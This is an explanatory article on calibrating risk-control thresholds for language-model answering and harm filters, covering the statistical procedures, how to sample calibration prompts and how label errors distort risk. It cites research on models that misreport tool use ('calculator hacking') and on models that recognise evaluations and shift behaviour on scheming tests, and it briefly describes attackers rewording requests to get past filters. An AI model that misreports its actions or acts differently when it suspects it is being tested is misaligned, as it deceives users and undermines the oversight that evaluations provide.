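# Setting a risk-control threshold for a language model: matching, labelling and counting the calibration prompts

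## What a risk-control threshold is and what it promises

A risk-control threshold is a cut-off on a numerical score that a language-model system uses to decide whether to act or hold back. In the simplest case, the system answers a question when its confidence exceeds, say, 0.8, and otherwise abstains by returning "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. The operator sets the threshold by applying a statistical procedure to labelled examples, rather than by feel, and the procedure comes with a proof that the error rate in later use will stay below a stated target. Statisticians developed these procedures for predictive models in general, usually testing them on image recognition and medical data, and researchers have since applied them to language models.

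A prompt here means the whole input the model receives, including the system prompt, the fixed template around the user's request, any retrieved text and the conversation so far. Calibration prompts are the labelled prompts the operator uses to choose the threshold. Deployment prompts are those the system receives in use. The score is the number the system compares with the threshold, such as the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. A higher threshold is stricter because fewer prompts score high enough to pass.

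The loss measures how bad one outcome is, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a system that answers or abstains, it is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right answer or an abstention. The risk at a given threshold is the average loss over a population of prompts. Before calibrating, the operator chooses a target risk, α, the highest risk they will accept. Some procedures also need a failure probability, δ, which is the accepted chance that the calibration sample yields a threshold whose true risk exceeds α.

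The same scheme works for a harm filter, where the score is a safety classifier's output and the system raises an alarm when the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets such a threshold to cap either the share of safe outputs that trigger an alarm or the share of unsafe outputs that don't.

### Joint risk and selective risk

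In deployment, a hypothetical system receives 90% routine prompts and 10% unusual ones. At its current threshold, it answers 90% of the routine prompts, and 2% of those answers are wrong. It answers half of the unusual prompts, and 20% of those answers are wrong. Out of 10,000 prompts, the 9,000 routine ones produce 8,100 answers with 162 errors, and the 1,000 unusual ones produce 500 answers with 100 errors. The total is 8,600 answers with 262 errors.

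The answer rate, which papers also call coverage or participation, is 86%. The joint risk, which is the share of all prompts that receive a wrong answer, is 2.6% (262 out of 10,000). The selective risk, which is the share of answers that are wrong, is 3.0% (262 out of 8,600).

The gap is small here because the system answers most prompts, but it can be large when the system answers few. A system that answers 5% of its prompts and gets half of them wrong has a joint risk of 2.5% and a selective risk of 50%. Joint risk suits an operator who counts errors per day of traffic, while selective risk is what matters to a user looking at an answer on the screen.

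The two risks also behave differently when the operator tightens the threshold, and the choice of procedure depends on this difference. Tightening can only withdraw answers. Each withdrawal reduces the number of errors by one if the answer was wrong and leaves it unchanged if the answer was right. Joint risk divides the number of errors by the total number of prompts, which does not change, so it can only fall or stay the same.

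The denominator of selective risk is the number of answers given, so it changes with the threshold. Suppose a slightly stricter threshold withdraws 600 of the 8,600 answers, and only 6 of those 600 were wrong. Joint risk falls from 2.62% to 2.56%, but selective risk rises from 262 in 8,600 (3.05%) to 256 in 8,000 (3.2%). Selective risk rises whenever the withdrawn answers had a lower error rate than the answers as a whole, which means the score ranks answers badly over some part of its range. A model that is confidently wrong on a cluster of unusual prompts will produce this effect.

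Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, express this in a form that is easy to calculate. Each wrong answer scores 1 − α, each right answer −α and each abstention 0. Provided the system answers at least one prompt, selective risk is at most α exactly when the average score is zero or less. With α = 5%, the running example totals 262 − 0.05 × 8,600 = −168 over the 10,000 prompts, so it meets the target. But as the threshold relaxes, each right answer it admits lowers the total by 0.05 and each wrong one raises it by 0.95, so the total goes up and down. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) makes the same observation, and so its method relies on large-sample approximation.

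### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a rule for losses that can only fall as the threshold tightens. Joint risk qualifies and selective risk does not. Write n for the number of calibration prompts, B for the largest value the loss can take (here 1), and R̂(λ) for the empirical risk, the average loss on the calibration prompts at threshold λ. The operator takes the least strict threshold that satisfies

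(n/(n+1)) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

The left-hand side can be read as an average over n + 1 prompts, made up of the n real ones and an imaginary one on which the system does as badly as possible. With 1,000 calibration prompts, k wrong answers and α = 5%, the condition becomes (k + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.05, so a threshold passes if it produces at most 49 wrong answers. The threshold in the running example would produce about 26, so it passes, and the operator tries more lenient thresholds, stopping before the count exceeds 49.

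The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next prompt is at most α. The proof is short.

Suppose the next deployment prompt and its correct label were added to the n calibration prompts. Let λ* be the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 prompts is at most α. The operator cannot compute λ*, because the new prompt's label is unknown, so the actual rule uses the maximum loss B for that prompt. Any threshold that satisfies the rule therefore keeps the true average over the n + 1 prompts at or below α, which means the operator's threshold is at least as strict as λ*. Since tightening the threshold cannot raise the loss, the new prompt's loss at the operator's threshold is no higher than at λ*.

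The last step is to bound the expected loss at λ*. This step assumes that the prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. Given the collection of n + 1 prompts, each is therefore equally likely to have arrived last. The value of λ* depends only on the collection, not on the order, so the expected loss of the last prompt at λ* is the average loss over the collection. By definition, λ* keeps that average at or below α.

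If no threshold passes, the rule uses the strictest one, which for joint risk means answering nothing. The rule is also only slightly stricter than the target requires. For independent, non-negative losses that satisfy a continuity condition, Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the expected risk is at least α − 2B/(n + 1), which is about 0.2 percentage points below the target at n = 1,000.

The guarantee requires the loss to be monotone in the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* constructs a non-monotone loss for which the same rule gives an expected loss arbitrarily close to B, the worst possible value, whatever α the operator chose. The paper proposes replacing the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any stricter one. This works when the loss is already nearly monotone, but it doesn't help with selective risk in the form that Wang and colleagues use. There,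 a right answer counts −α, but at a strict enough threshold it becomes an abstention and counts 0. The modified loss therefore gives no credit for right answers, and the operator would be left answering nothing.

Linear Expectation Constraints, a method also from 2026, ignores the problem. It takes the most lenient threshold at which the total on the calibration prompts is −1 or lower. Wang and colleagues constructed an exact case, with independent draws from a fixed population, in which the selective risk under that rule exceeds the target. The total can rise and fall as the threshold changes, so the rule has many chances to find a threshold that meets this condition by luck.

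### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests, so it does not need a monotone loss.

1. The operator fixes a finite list of candidate thresholds. For each one the hypothesis to be knocked down is that the threshold is bad, meaning that its true risk exceeds α.
2. For each candidate the operator computes a p-value from the calibration prompts. For selective risk with right-or-wrong answers, this is the probability of seeing as few errors as the sample contains, or fewer, among that many answers if the true error rate were exactly α. The binomial distribution gives it directly. A small p-value is evidence that the threshold is safe.
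3. The operator combines the tests so that the chance of passing even one bad threshold is at most δ.

The last step is needed because each test adds another chance of accepting a bad threshold. If 20 candidates were all bad and their tests independent, testing each at δ = 10% would let at least one through with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The usual fix is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. It is valid but often stricter than necessary, because neighbouring thresholds share nearly all their answers and their tests nearly always agree.

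Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The operator puts the candidates in order before looking at the calibration data, normally from strict to lenient, tests each at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. Here is such a scan on 1,000 hypothetical calibration prompts, with α = 5% and δ = 10%, for the system in the running example:

| Threshold | Answers | Wrong | Selective risk in the sample | p-value | Outcome |
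|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 0.002 | pass |
| 0.90 | 650 | 18 | 2.8% | 0.003 | pass |
| 0.80 | 860 | 26 | 3.0% | 0.003 | pass |
| 0.70 | 930 | 42 | 4.5% | 0.28 | fail, stop |
| 0.60 | | | | | no test |

The operator deploys 0.80, the most lenient certified threshold. A threshold is certified if it passes a valid test of "risk at most α" on the calibration prompts. At 0.70 the error rate in the sample is still under 5%, but a threshold with a true rate of exactly 5% would have a 28% chance of producing 42 errors or fewer, so the evidence is too weak to certify it. A Bonferroni correction over 100 candidates would require a p-value of at most 0.001 and would not have certified 0.80 either.

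Each candidate can safely be tested at the full δ because the scan stops at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test. With a valid p-value, that happens with probability at most δ, so the probability of certifying any bad threshold is also at most δ. This bound holds even if selective risk is not monotonic along the order, although the scan may then stop too early and lose the operator some answers.

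The order of the candidates must not depend on the calibration labels, and the scan must stop at the first failure. Both conditions are easy to break in practice. An operator who continues past a failure to see whether a more lenient candidate passes is running many tests with no correction. The strictest thresholds can also leave so few answers that even an error-free record is too little evidence to pass, which would end the scan at the first candidate. In their image-recognition experiment with abstention, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped thresholds that left fewer than 25 answers. How many are enough depends on α and δ. Such a rule is harmless so long as it uses scores and not labels.

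Failures can occur as often as the failure probability, δ, allows. *Learn then Test* reports an experiment on small photographs that used a refinement of fixed-sequence testing to control two risks at once, with δ = 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the chosen settings broke the desired limits 10% of the time.

### Average guarantees and high-probability guarantees

An operator calibrates once, or at most a few times, and each calibration yields one threshold with one true risk. Both guarantees describe what would happen over many repetitions with fresh calibration samples, so neither gives the true risk of the threshold the operator ends up with.

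Under conformal risk control, the mean of the true risks over those repetitions is at most α, but many individual repetitions exceed α because the rule is tight. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to images of gut polyps, with a target of 10% for the missed share of polyp pixels and 1,000 calibration images. Over 1,000 random splits, the risk averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits must have landed above 10%, though part of the spread comes from measuring each on only 781 held-out images. In *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, Angelopoulos and Bates (2022) calculate the spread due to calibration alone for a closely related method. With a 10% error target and 1,000 calibration points, the true error rate typically lies between 8% and 12%.

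Under Learn Then Test, all but a fraction δ of the repetitions yield a threshold with true risk at most α. Schirmer and colleagues, who offer both kinds of control for their harm monitor, describe the high-probability kind as the stronger for deployment, though it gives a more conservative threshold and usually needs a larger calibration set. That description is fair in practice, but neither guarantee logically implies the other. A high-probability guarantee does not limit the risk in the remaining fraction δ, so the mean risk can exceed α. With α = 5% and δ = 10%, it could in principle reach 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%, if every threshold in that fraction were wrong on every prompt, though nothing like that is likely with a reasonable score.

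The high-probability guarantee is better for most single deployments, because the operator relies on one threshold from one calibration sample. The average guarantee makes more sense for someone who recalibrates often, or who runs many systems and is responsible for their total risk.

A method's name does not reliably show which of these guarantees it gives. The 2024 paper that introduced conformal risk control bounds the average, and Schirmer and colleagues use the name the same way. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses it for fixed-sequence testing, which scans from strict to lenient thresholds, stops at the first failure and bounds selective risk with probability 1 − δ. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, also attribute a 1 − δ bound on selective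 risk to conformal risk control. They compute it from the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. Among 100 candidate thresholds, their rule picks the most lenient one whose bound meets the target, and it does not stop at the first failure. Since selective risk is not monotone, the fixed-sequence argument does not cover that choice.

A result stated with a δ may still bound the risk only on average over calibration samples. Wang and colleagues use one batch of labelled data to certify a safe starting threshold and a separate batch to search for a more lenient one near it. Their δ covers only the chance that the first batch is unrepresentative. The risk they bound is still an average over draws of the second batch, so the risk at any one final threshold may exceed the target. It is safer to check what the probability in a paper ranges over, and to describe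 the method as "average over calibration samples" or "with probability 1 − δ", than to go by the method's name.

### The assumption about prompts

Both procedures assume that deployment prompts are statistically like the calibration prompts. Conformal risk control needs exchangeability. Independent draws from one fixed population are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite log of past prompts, although these draws are not quite independent. The proof uses exchangeability in only one step, where the new prompt is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 prompts.

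*Learn then Test* assumes more: it computes the p-value on the assumption that the calibration prompts are independent and identically distributed. The number of errors among 860 answers follows a binomial distribution only if each answer is a separate draw with the same chance of being wrong. If the 1,000 calibration prompts were 100 prompts in ten light rewordings each, the errors would cluster and the p-value of 0.003 would overstate the evidence. The result carries over to deployment only if the chance of error is the same there. If the mix of prompts changes, the true risk at the certified threshold can change without any sign of it in the calibration data.

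The score must also be fixed before calibration. If an operator tunes the score on the calibration prompts and then picks a threshold on the same prompts, the score has already adapted to them, so they are no longer like new prompts. Kotte combines several scores into one and keeps the guarantee by learning the combination on separate data.

Neither procedure assumes that the model is accurate or that its confidence tracks correctness. As Angelopoulos and Bates stress for conformal methods generally, the guarantee holds for any score, but the score determines whether the result is useful. With a useless score, the system hardly ever answers, or the procedure certifies no thresholds.

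Even when every assumption holds, the operator gets a guarantee only on the average over prompts, not on any particular prompt or group of prompts. Angelopoulos and Bates illustrate this with a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is always right for group A and always wrong for group B has a 10% error rate, so it meets a 10% target. They add that, for predictions given as sets of possible answers, a guarantee for every individual input is impossible in general without further assumptions.

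The running example has a milder version of the same problem. A threshold of 0.80 correctly passes at α = 5%, since its selective risk is 3.0%. But one in five answers to unusual prompts is wrong, which is four times the target. A lawyer with an odd case or a patient with a rare condition would send mostly unusual prompts, and the certificate does not cover those prompts as a group. To address this, Salem and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group that the operator can define in advance, which requires enough labelled prompts from every group and a smaller failure probability for each test.

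## Defining the deployment prompts and drawing a matching sample

A risk guarantee covers a population of prompts, so the operator has to define that population before drawing a sample from it. A usable definition lets anyone decide whether a logged prompt belongs. "Questions from our customers" is too vague, because two people could follow it and collect very different prompts.

Suppose an insurer wants a threshold for an assistant that answers questions about claims. Its definition might look like this:

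| Item | Example entry | What a change alters |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Policyholders using the mobile app | Which prompts arrive |
| Languages | English and Spanish | Which prompts arrive |
| Tasks | Existing home-insurance claims | Which prompts arrive |
| Conversation length | Up to 20 user turns | Which prompts arrive |
| Period | October to December | Which prompts arrive, and sometimes the right answer |
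| System prompt and template | The wording in force on 1 October | The text of every prompt, and so the score and the answer |
| Retrieved text | Five passages from the claims manual | The text of every prompt, and so the score and the answer |
| Tools | Read-only access to the claims database | The answer, even to an identical prompt |
| Model version and decoding settings | One fixed version, temperature 0.7 | The answer to an identical prompt, and so the score and the loss |

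Decoding settings control how the model picks each word. Temperature, for example, sets how much randomness goes into the choice.

The last column determines what the operator must redo after a change. If only the mix of arriving prompts changes, the expected loss on any given prompt stays the same, and the operator can sometimes correct for the difference by weighting prompts they have already labelled. If the model version or the template changes, the old scores and labels belong to answers the system no longer gives, so the operator has to run the prompts again and label the new answers. Time can cause both problems. For example, when the insurer revises its policy terms, customers ask new questions, and the right answer to some old questions changes.

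The entries about users need to be specific. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) compared samples of English prompts from WildChat, a public log of about a million conversations with OpenAI models. They measured overlap with MAUVE, a score that falls towards 0 as two collections of text diverge. Earlier and later prompts scored 0.54 on average, while prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored 0.05. A definition that omits region would not distinguish between those places.

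The entries about the system need the same care, as a forecasting exercise at OpenAI showed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message and had a newer model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies as their forecast of the misbehaviour rate after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later found 35.2.

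To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies to conversations from its own deployment. The model and the prompts were the same as in production, so any remaining difference had to come from the test environment. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They suspect that their sampling software differed from the production software. An operator can run a similar check without labels by putting a few hundred logged prompts through the calibration software and comparing the scores with those the live system recorded.

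### Where the prompts can come from

A random sample of the system's own recent traffic is the closest match, but privacy rules leave gaps in it. Williams and colleagues sampled user turns uniformly from about 1.3 million conversations, after software had removed identifying details. They included only users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and left out Temporary Chats, employees, enterprise and API customers, and every conversation with a file attached. They note that their rates best represent this filtered traffic. A threshold calibrated on such a log would have the same limit, and people who opt out may well ask more sensitive questions than other users.

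A long sampling window covers seasonal variation, but a short one is closer to the traffic about to arrive. Williams and colleagues chose a long window and later concluded that recent traffic might have been better, because misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. That comparison is hard to interpret because the system prompt changed during each deployment.

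Real prompts no longer match the deployment prompts once someone selects them for difficulty. OpenAI also keeps a set of production prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared forecasts from that set with forecasts from the uniform sample, on 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of disallowed content had changed by at least half between models. Forecasts from the uniform sample got the direction of change right in 12 cases and those from the difficult prompts in 7, about as many as guessing would. The assumption that nothing would change was harder to beat, and for GPT-5.4 the uniform sample's forecasts were more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories. Some public benchmarks also select for difficulty. *Prosa* (2026) describes Arena-Hard-Auto as 500 challenging prompts picked from the logs of a public chat site.

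Before launch there is no traffic to sample, and a pilot with real users is usually the best substitute. The operator can ask participants for consent to read what they type, which removes much of the privacy problem. But pilots are small and recruitment costs money. Volunteers and staff also know they are testing the system, so they may give it puzzles instead of their own problems.

An operator with no users can use public chat logs. The WildChat project gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish their conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had recent OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, and the resulting misbehaviour rates were a usable guide to the rates in production. In the related study by Williams and colleagues,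 forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent production data.

That is good for a log two to three years out of date, but too coarse for setting a threshold. If the true risk were 2.44 times the risk on the calibration prompts, a system calibrated to 5% would have a risk of about 12%. The log is weakest on work with tools. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to such work than in the others. About two-thirds of their sampled conversations had at most two user turns, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

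Benchmarks save labelling work because they come with answers. Studies of risk-control thresholds usually split one benchmark at random into calibration and test prompts, which ensures that the two sets match. An operator can't assume that benchmark prompts will match deployment prompts in the same way. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) describes the prompts in prominent benchmarks as highly formal, closer to standardised tests or technical documents than to the loose and ambiguous requests of real users.

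Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from another public chat log. On a score based on shared words, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. A score based on meaning gave almost the same result. Part of this gap arises because the benchmarks cover a narrow subject, while everyday queries have little in common with one another. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks.

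Prompts written by a language model cost little and raise few privacy concerns, but they differ from real ones in ways that matter for risk. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) gave 24 user simulators the goals of real WildChat users and had them converse with an assistant. A model then described each user's behavior, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers, and the team grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters. They compared the spread of real and simulated users across these clusters with a divergence that is 0 when the two spreads are identical. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. The closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the closest one on writing had been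 trained on WildChat itself. These simulators started from real goals, so prompts that a model invents from nothing are likely to differ more from real ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulated customers. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave complete information at the start and seldom objected when the assistant made a mistake. The assistant therefore succeeded more often with them than with people, so a threshold calibrated on such conversations would be too lenient.

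Red-team prompts, which testers write to make a system fail, have the opposite bias. They over-represent failures, so a threshold calibrated on them alone may be needlessly strict for ordinary traffic and still be unsafe for other kinds of unusual prompts.

A calibration prompt can also mislead because the model recognises it as a test. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from regenerated replies to real conversations. Recognising a test need not change behaviour, but *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which examine how a model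 chooses to behave. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment evaluation in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming and in none of the runs on tests of coding, maths and question answering. The danger is therefore probably greater for a harm filter than for a system that answers factual questions. If every calibration prompt looks like a test, weighting cannot correct the mismatch, because the sample contains no evidence of how the model behaves when a prompt does not look like one.

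### The unit of sampling

As the previous section noted, rewordings of one question are not independent prompts. Nor are ten turns in one conversation, where an early misunderstanding can spoil every later answer. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster, such as a set of paraphrases, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a cluster, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry about as much information. For 1,000 prompts made of 100 questions in ten wordings each, this number is 100 if ρ = 1 and only 526 even if ρ = 0.1.

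The correction is an approximation, and Kaur warns against putting the reduced number into an exact binomial calculation. An operator who has to keep clusters in the sample needs a statistical model of clustered outcomes. Drawing one prompt from each cluster is simpler.

Sampling several responses to each prompt causes similar confusion. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four of the prompts. Users receive one response per prompt, so the rate that matters to them is the share of all 1,640 responses that were harmful, which the report does not give.

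For exam and maths questions, the natural unit is the problem family, which is one underlying problem in all its versions. Chen and Li (2026) use it in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* to calibrate thresholds for two small open-weight models. They split a collection of maths problems into non-overlapping sets of 400 families for training, 200 for development, 500 for calibration and 500 for testing. Each model attempts each calibration problem once, under the same fixed decoding settings as in deployment. The guarantee only needs the families to be exchangeable, so dependence between the words within an attempt doesn't affect it.

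Drawing one turn from each conversation can distort the mix of prompts. Suppose half of all conversations have one user turn and half have nine, so that short conversations supply 10% of prompts. If the operator picks conversations at random and takes one turn from each, short conversations supply 50% of the sample, and long ones, where errors may build up, are under-represented. The operator can correct this by picking each conversation with probability proportional to its number of turns, T, and then picking one of its turns at random. Every turn in the log then has the same chance of being picked, since T/(total turns) × 1/T = 1/(total turns). Sampling turns uniformly, as Williams and colleagues did, gives the same mix, and in a very large log a small sample will seldom include two turns from one conversation.

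Natural repeats should stay in the sample. If two customers independently ask the same question, those are separate draws, and deleting one as a duplicate would understate how common the question is.

When a few customers send much of the traffic, the operator must decide whether the guarantee covers new customers as well as current ones. Suppose five companies send half the traffic. A random sample of the log represents those five well but gives little information about the companies that will sign up next month. If the guarantee is to cover new customers, the sampling unit is the customer, so 1,000 prompts from 20 customers is a small sample.

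The same unit should govern how the operator splits the data:

1. Choose the largest group whose prompts resemble one another, usually the user or the user's organisation.
2. Assign each group at random, and as a whole, to one of three sets: for tuning the score, for choosing the threshold, or for a final check.
3. Draw the calibration prompts from the second set only, allowing for how many prompts each group sends.

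If one user's prompts end up in two sets, the score may already be fitted to that user's habits before calibration starts, and the final check will give better results than it should. Services without accounts need another way to group prompts by user. Seegmiller and Preum use anonymised IP addresses, which work less well where people in an office share one connection.

### Filtering

Operators often clean a calibration set before using it, and some kinds of cleaning invalidate the guarantee. A common example is dropping questions for which the model produced no acceptable answer, on the grounds that no threshold could have helped.

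In a hypothetical set of 1,000 calibration prompts, the model has no acceptable answer to 100 but is confident enough to answer 40 of them, all wrongly. It answers 820 of the other 900, 20 of them wrongly. If the operator drops the 100 hard prompts, selective risk is 20 in 820, or 2.4%, and the threshold appears to meet a 5% target. Deployment still includes the hard prompts, so the true selective risk is 60 in 860, or 7.0%.

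Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, filter in this way deliberately and account for the questions they drop. Their system returns a set of possible answers and fails when none is acceptable. They first choose how many times to ask the model each question, so that the share of questions with no acceptable answer among the samples is at most α, with probability 1 − δ. They then drop the calibration questions with no acceptable answer among their samples. On the rest, they use conformal risk control to choose an uncertainty cut-off for discarding doubtful answers, keeping the chance of discarding every acceptable one to at most β.

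The limit β therefore covers only questions for which the model has already produced an acceptable answer. An operator cannot identify these in deployment without knowing the correct answers, so the failure rate for all questions has to combine both stages. If a share r of questions fails at the first stage, the total failure rate is at most r + (1 − r)β. Since r is at most α, the total is at most α + β − αβ, which is 14.5% when α = 5% and β = 10%. On a set of trivia questions with a small open-weight model, SAFER had a measured failure rate of 13.2% ± 1.6 percentage points. The paper states the combined bound with probability 1 − δ, but conformal risk control bounds only an average over calibration samples, so it is safer to read the combined bound as an average too.

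*Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions that have no acceptable answer and gives each one an infinitely bad score, so that it counts as a failure at any usable threshold. The paper argues that filtering changes the calibration distribution and is especially harmful when calibration and deployment questions come from different subjects. Its guarantee covers every question, but the operator cannot choose an α below a certain minimum. Keeping the questions is the better default because it yields one figure that applies to all traffic. SAFER's filtering is sound as long as nobody quotes the 10% as applying to every question.

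Other filters are likewise harmless if the live system also applies them before answering, which it can do only if they do not depend on the label. The insurer can leave out messages with attachments if its assistant passes all such messages to a person. It must keep prompts on which the annotators disagreed, because the live system has no annotators and will answer some of those prompts. It should also keep runs that hit a length limit before finishing. Chen and Li count such runs in the total but treat them as infinitely uncertain, so the system withholds them.

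### Sampling rare prompts on purpose

A random sample may contain too few rare prompts to measure the risk on them. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the population into groups, or strata, and drawing a chosen number of prompts from each. The proportions of the groups in the sample may then differ from those in deployment, so the operator weights each prompt by its group's share of deployment divided by that group's share of the sample.

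The system from the previous section receives 90% routine and 10% unusual prompts. Suppose the operator labels 500 of each. Each routine prompt gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each unusual prompt a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With the answer and error rates given earlier, the sample looks like this:

| Group | Prompts | Answers | Wrong | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
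| Routine | 500 | 450 | 9 | 1.8 | 810 | 16.2 |
| Unusual | 500 | 250 | 50 | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 59 | | 860 | 26.2 |

Without weights, selective risk is 59 in 700, or 8.4%, so the system would wrongly fail a 5% target. With weights, it is 26.2 in 860, or 3.0%, which is the true figure for this system. The operator also has 250 answers for judging performance on unusual prompts, whereas a purely random sample would have supplied about 50.

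A weighted count of errors does not follow a binomial distribution, so the p-value from the previous section no longer applies. The operator needs a test designed for weighted data, or a separate threshold and test for each group. The operator also needs accurate group shares, and can estimate them from a large number of unlabelled prompts if the rule for assigning a prompt to a group uses only what the live system can observe.

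Weighting cannot make up for a kind of prompt that is missing from the sample. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. They propose using stratified sampling to find such failures, then correcting for the bias it introduces. They add that this would still miss risks from a model's new abilities if old conversations never require those abilities.

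### Hostile users

All these methods assume that the choice of threshold doesn't affect which prompts arrive. Hostile users break that assumption. Someone who wants to get a harmful request past a filter can keep rewording it until a version gets through, and if the operator then moves the threshold, the attacker starts rewording again to get past the new one. The operator therefore has no fixed population of prompts to sample beforehand.

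The rate per prompt also understates the risk from a persistent attacker. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers learn from each failure and may do better.

A collection of past attacks is a poor substitute for the missing population, because a threshold that works on one set of attacks may fail on another. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested detectors for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads. The best detector changed from one test collection to another, and performance depended heavily on the threshold.

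An operator can measure how often one defined attack procedure succeeds against a fixed system. Under Kaur's rule, a whole campaign then counts as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last. A second trial must start again with a different attacker or random seed and carry nothing over from the first. The operator can report that success rate separately, and should state in the definition of the population that the certified threshold does not cover people who are trying to defeat it.

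## Labelling the calibration prompts

A risk-control procedure keeps the rate of answers labelled wrong below the target. If the labels contain errors, that guarantee still holds, but it doesn't necessarily hold for the rate of answers that are actually wrong, which is the rate the operator cares about.

### How label errors move the risk

Take all the answers a system gives at one threshold. Let r be the true selective risk, m the share of wrong answers that the labeller misses, and f the share of right answers that the labeller marks wrong. The answers labelled wrong are the errors the labeller catches plus the false alarms:

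observed risk = r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f.

Suppose r = 8%, m = 50% and f = 1%. Out of 10,000 answers, 800 are wrong and the labeller catches 400 of them. The other 9,200 are right, but the labeller marks 92 of them wrong. The observed risk is 492 in 10,000, or 4.9%, so a 5% target appears to be met. More labels of the same kind would only make the 4.9% estimate more precise.

The formula for joint risk is nearly the same, but r is now the share of all prompts that receive a wrong answer. The second term becomes (a − r)f, where a is the answer rate, because an abstention cannot produce a false alarm.

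An operator who knows m and f can solve for the true risk, provided m + f is below 1:

r = (observed risk − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the example, this gives (4.92% − 1%)/0.49 = 8%. But m and f must describe the same kind of prompts at the same threshold. A strict threshold removes low-confidence answers and leaves high-confidence errors, which are probably harder to spot, especially for a labeller that is itself a language model with similar misconceptions. If the labeller misses 30% of errors across all prompts but 50% of those above the threshold, an operator who uses the 30% figure gets a corrected risk of 5.7% instead of 8%.

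### Random errors and one-sided errors

Misses lower the observed risk and false alarms raise it. If the true risk r is 8% and the miss rate m is 50%, the two effects cancel when the false-alarm rate f is about 4.3%. Right answers usually far outnumber wrong ones, so flipping labels at random creates more false alarms than misses and makes the threshold too strict.

Salem and colleagues show this in an experiment with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on multiple-choice science questions. They flipped a random share of the calibration labels, chose a threshold for a 10% target on selective risk, and measured the result on test questions with clean labels:

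| Labels flipped | Selective risk | Answer rate | Trials with risk above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0% | 84.9% | 11% |
| 1% | 6.5% | 83.0% | 6% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 56.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 8.5% | 0% |

The first row is identical to the paper's result for a single global threshold, so the experiment seems to test that simpler method rather than the hierarchical one the paper proposes.

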